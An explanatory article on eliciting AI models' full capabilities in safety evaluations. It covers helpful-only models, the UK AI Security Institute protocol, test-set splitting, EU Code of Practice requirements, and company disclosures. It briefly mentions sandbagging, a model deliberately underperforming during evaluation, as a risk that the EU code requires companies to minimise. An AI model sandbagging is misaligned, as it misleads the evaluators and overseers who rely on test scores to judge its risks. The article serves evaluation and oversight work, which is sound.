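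An easier approach is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, one the developer has trained to comply with every request. Redwood Research argues that this training should remove causes of underperformance that appear across many tasks, such as reluctance to discuss dangerous subjects, but is less likely to remove those that appear on only a few strategically important tasks. It may also leave a benign gap in place. For example, it can make a model willing to answer questions in an unfamiliar notation, but it won't teach the model to read that notation unless the training data happen to include it.

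### Borrowing a limit from well-trained tasks

When nobody can demonstrate a task well, an evaluator may only be able to estimate the limit of a model's ability indirectly. Companies use RL heavily on tasks that software can grade, such as programming, and this probably brings out much of what their models can do on those tasks. An evaluator could assume that, with proper elicitation, the model would do as well on a messy, hard-to-grade task as on the kinds of task it practised.

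Comparing a model's abilities across fields requires a common scale, because 80% on a programming test and 80% on a biology test may reflect very different levels of ability. One candidate is METR's time horizon, which is how long an expert needs for tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. If a model's horizon is eight hours in programming but one hour in laboratory planning, the evaluator would assume eight hours for both.

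An evaluator who assumes that a low score reflects poor elicitation will overstate the model's ability if the model actually lacks the knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found that their models couldn't transfer a skill to a setting that pre-training had barely covered, even with RL in that setting. Overstating ability makes a safety decision more cautious than necessary, which may be acceptable. But it is dangerous for someone who plans to use AI systems for safety research, because they would be relying on an ability the systems lack.

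An evaluator who assumes that a model is about as good at a neglected task as at the tasks it practised will underestimate it if pre-training has made it better at the neglected one. Redwood Research suggests that a model might be able to identify who runs an anonymous account from its writing style, which a person testing the model in a hurry would be unlikely to work out. Companies have little reason to train for this skill, and programming scores don't measure it. Wen and colleagues' models were better than human annotators at guessing which blog post a man had written.

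Measuring tasks by expert time can also lead an evaluator to underestimate a model. A person may need weeks to search a large archive that a model can read in an hour, so a model with an eight-hour horizon in programming might manage archive work that takes an expert far longer. A misuser may also allow the model many more attempts, or much longer reasoning, than the company did during RL, so the limit applies only to a similar budget.

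An evaluator could test the assumption by choosing 20 neglected types of task at random, eliciting the model on each as well as possible, and counting the types on which it exceeds the limit. If there are none, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model would exceed the limit on fewer than 14% of such types. That would be useful evidence, but a 14% failure rate is still high for a claim about weapons.

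The assumption also rules out less as models improve. Once a model can do a week of expert programming, an evaluator who relies on the assumption can no longer rule out that the model could do a week of expert work on a weapon. The assumption is a reasonable, cautious starting point for choosing safeguards, but it doesn't support a claim that the model can't do something.

### The UK protocol for elicitation experiments

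In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published a summary of a protocol that its evaluation team had spent two months introducing across its work on hacking, autonomous systems and criminal misuse. The protocol is a checklist that aims for scientific rigour, shared knowledge within the institute, and skilled elicitation.

Rigorous researchers establish a baseline, the model's score before they try to improve it. They decide what type of analysis to do and run a small pilot study. They also check whether the tuning data differ from the test data, and make sure that test answers don't leak into the tuning data.

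International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide that a group of ten governments and government bodies produced, turns this last point into a procedure and refers to the UK institute for the details. Evaluators divide the test items into three separate sets:

1. An exploratory set of two to five items, for trying things by hand and reading the answers.
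2. A tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings.
3. An evaluation set, typically the remaining 20% to 30%, which the evaluators don't look at until they have finished tuning.

The separation prevents evaluators from choosing a prompt that happens to suit the final questions. According to the guide, these shares are a rule of thumb, and the number of tuning items usually matters more.

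Dividing a test's items purely at random can itself leave a type of task out of one of the sets. Suppose a test has 200 items, of which five go to exploration, 150 to tuning and 45 to the final evaluation. If four items use an unusual notation, there is a 36% chance that none of them reaches the evaluation set. An evaluator can avoid this by dividing each type of task separately, though even all four items would be too few to measure a skill well.

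The UK institute's researchers report results in a consistent format and record what failed as well as what worked. A reader who sees a low score can judge the elicitation only by knowing what the evaluators tried. Under the international guide, evaluators should record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

The third aim covers elicitation techniques. Researchers find and fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try prompting techniques that might help, including asking for step-by-step reasoning. The institute describes the more intuitive parts of this work as evolving norms and has set up a working group to develop them.

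Finding fixable failures requires reading the model's attempts. METR (2024) recommended judging failures by how easily further elicitation seemed likely to fix them, but described its advice as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" that it hadn't confirmed by experiment. The international guide lists misread instructions, badly formatted answers and subtle refusals as failures that an average score can hide. It also warns that the company hosting a model may serve a degraded version of it. Evaluators can check for this by comparing their early results with published ones.

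The UK institute's later post *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* adds that evaluators can't tell from a pass rate alone how much the model would gain from more engineering effort. Two models may both score 40% after a week of engineering work, even though one stopped improving on the second day and the other gained ten points on the last day. Only the first result gives much reason to think the evaluators are near the limit of what their methods can achieve.

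These procedures improve the evidence, but the evaluator still has to draw the conclusion. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science explicitly puts the interpretation of results outside the scope of its guide. But it advises evaluators to consider whether a test covers the relevant tasks, and to prefer varied items.

### What the European code requires

The European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) connects elicitation to the decision to release a model. Signing is voluntary. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, companies that don't sign may show in other ways that they comply with the law behind it, which the Commission was due to start enforcing on August 2, 2026.

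Appendix 3.2, which sets the standard for elicitation, requires signatories to minimize both under-elicitation and model deception, such as sandbagging. It treats these as separate risks, which is sensible because a company that has shown its model to be honest may still have tested it badly. The appendix lists fine-tuning as one possible method, alongside prompting, tools and more computing power, but doesn't require it.

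Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams need enough time, which the code describes as at least 20 business days for most of the serious risks it covers. They also need suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and relevant information about its training data, which could be especially useful for finding data gaps. The code also requires enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

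Measure 4.1 requires companies to include a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, but the code doesn't give a number for it. Measure 7.3 requires companies to report to the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model, what tasks they used and how they scored them, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It doesn't explicitly require them to report the kinds of task that the tests left out.

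One exemption could make this omission serious. A company can skip the independent external evaluation that the code otherwise requires if its new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must, among other conditions, score no higher than the earlier one on a set of light benchmarks. A low score caused by a data gap could therefore help a model qualify, and the outside evaluators who might have found the gap would not test it. The European Commission partly guards against this by requiring a wide safety margin for measurement errors and by excluding models with known differences that could materially increase the risk.

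### What companies have disclosed

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had disclosed about elicitation for that year's models with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. Three of the companies had reported relevant methods.

| Company and model | Attempts and computing power | Tools, software and prompts | Changes to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible length limits in hacking tests, five attempts at long virology questions | Tools, scaffolds, and prompts revised after studying failures | Helpful-only versions in weapons tests |
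| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 12 attempts at hacking challenges | Tools in hacking tests, scaffolds and prompts "where relevant" | Helpful-only versions, for unspecified tests |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests | Tools, prompts, and scaffolds that let the model reflect on its work | None listed |

The institute found no mention of elicitation methods for Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3-Max. An evaluator who saw a low score for one of those models therefore had almost no basis for judging whether the model could do better.

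The disclosures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are much more useful, but they mostly describe ways to get more from a model that already understands the task. None of the entries mentions fine-tuning on demonstrations of the dangerous task, which Hubinger's argument relies on and which Hofstätter and colleagues recommend where possible. None identifies the kinds of task the tests missed. The entries are brief summaries, so the companies may have done more than they list. Still, a helpful-only model with good tools and 12 attempts could fail repeatedly because it lacked one worked example.

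### What a report should state

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, advises evaluators to provide enough information for people to understand, trust and responsibly use their results. When evaluators claim that a model lacks an ability, readers need to know where they looked for it, how hard they tried to find it and how wrong the score could be.

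In an invented chemistry evaluation, the evaluators identify 20 equally common types of question that matter and manage to write items and demonstrations for 16 of them. Three rounds of elicitation raise the score by 15, 8 and 4 percentage points, after which the model gets 47% of 400 new questions right. The company would add stronger safeguards if the model could score 70% on the whole subject, and it wants to claim that the model would score below that.

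Sampling error adds about 5 points to the upper end of the estimate. Since each round gained roughly half as much as the one before, further rounds of the same kind might add another 4 points in total, which brings the upper estimate for the covered types to 56%. For the four types without items, the cautious assumption is that the model would answer everything correctly. The upper estimate for the whole subject is then

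$$0.8 \times 56\% + 0.2 \times 100\% \approx 65\%.$$

The company's claim holds, but it would fail if the threshold were 60%. It would also fail if one type of question were enough to cause serious harm, because an average can't show that the model is safe on a type nobody tested. The projected gain of four points is the weakest part of the calculation. It may be about right if the evaluators continue in the same way, but a new kind of example could produce a sudden jump, as happened when GPT-4o played chess.

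The evaluators' report could set this out in a few lines.

| What to state | Entry for the invented evaluation |
|---|---|
| Task types covered | 16 of 20, with the number of items for each |
| Task types not covered | Four, listed by name, with the reason for leaving each out |
| Examples used | Five demonstrations per covered type, written by chemists and showing full working |
| Budget | Three evaluators for 20 working days, fine-tuning included, one attempt per question in the final test |
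| Gain from the last round | 4 points, after gains of 15 and 8, with the method used in each round |
| Margin allowed | 18 points, from a measured 47% to an upper estimate of 65% |

Measure 7.2 of the European code also requires companies to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. One such condition here would be that somebody publishes good worked examples of the four missing types. If that happens, the evaluators should test the model again, even if the company hasn't changed it.
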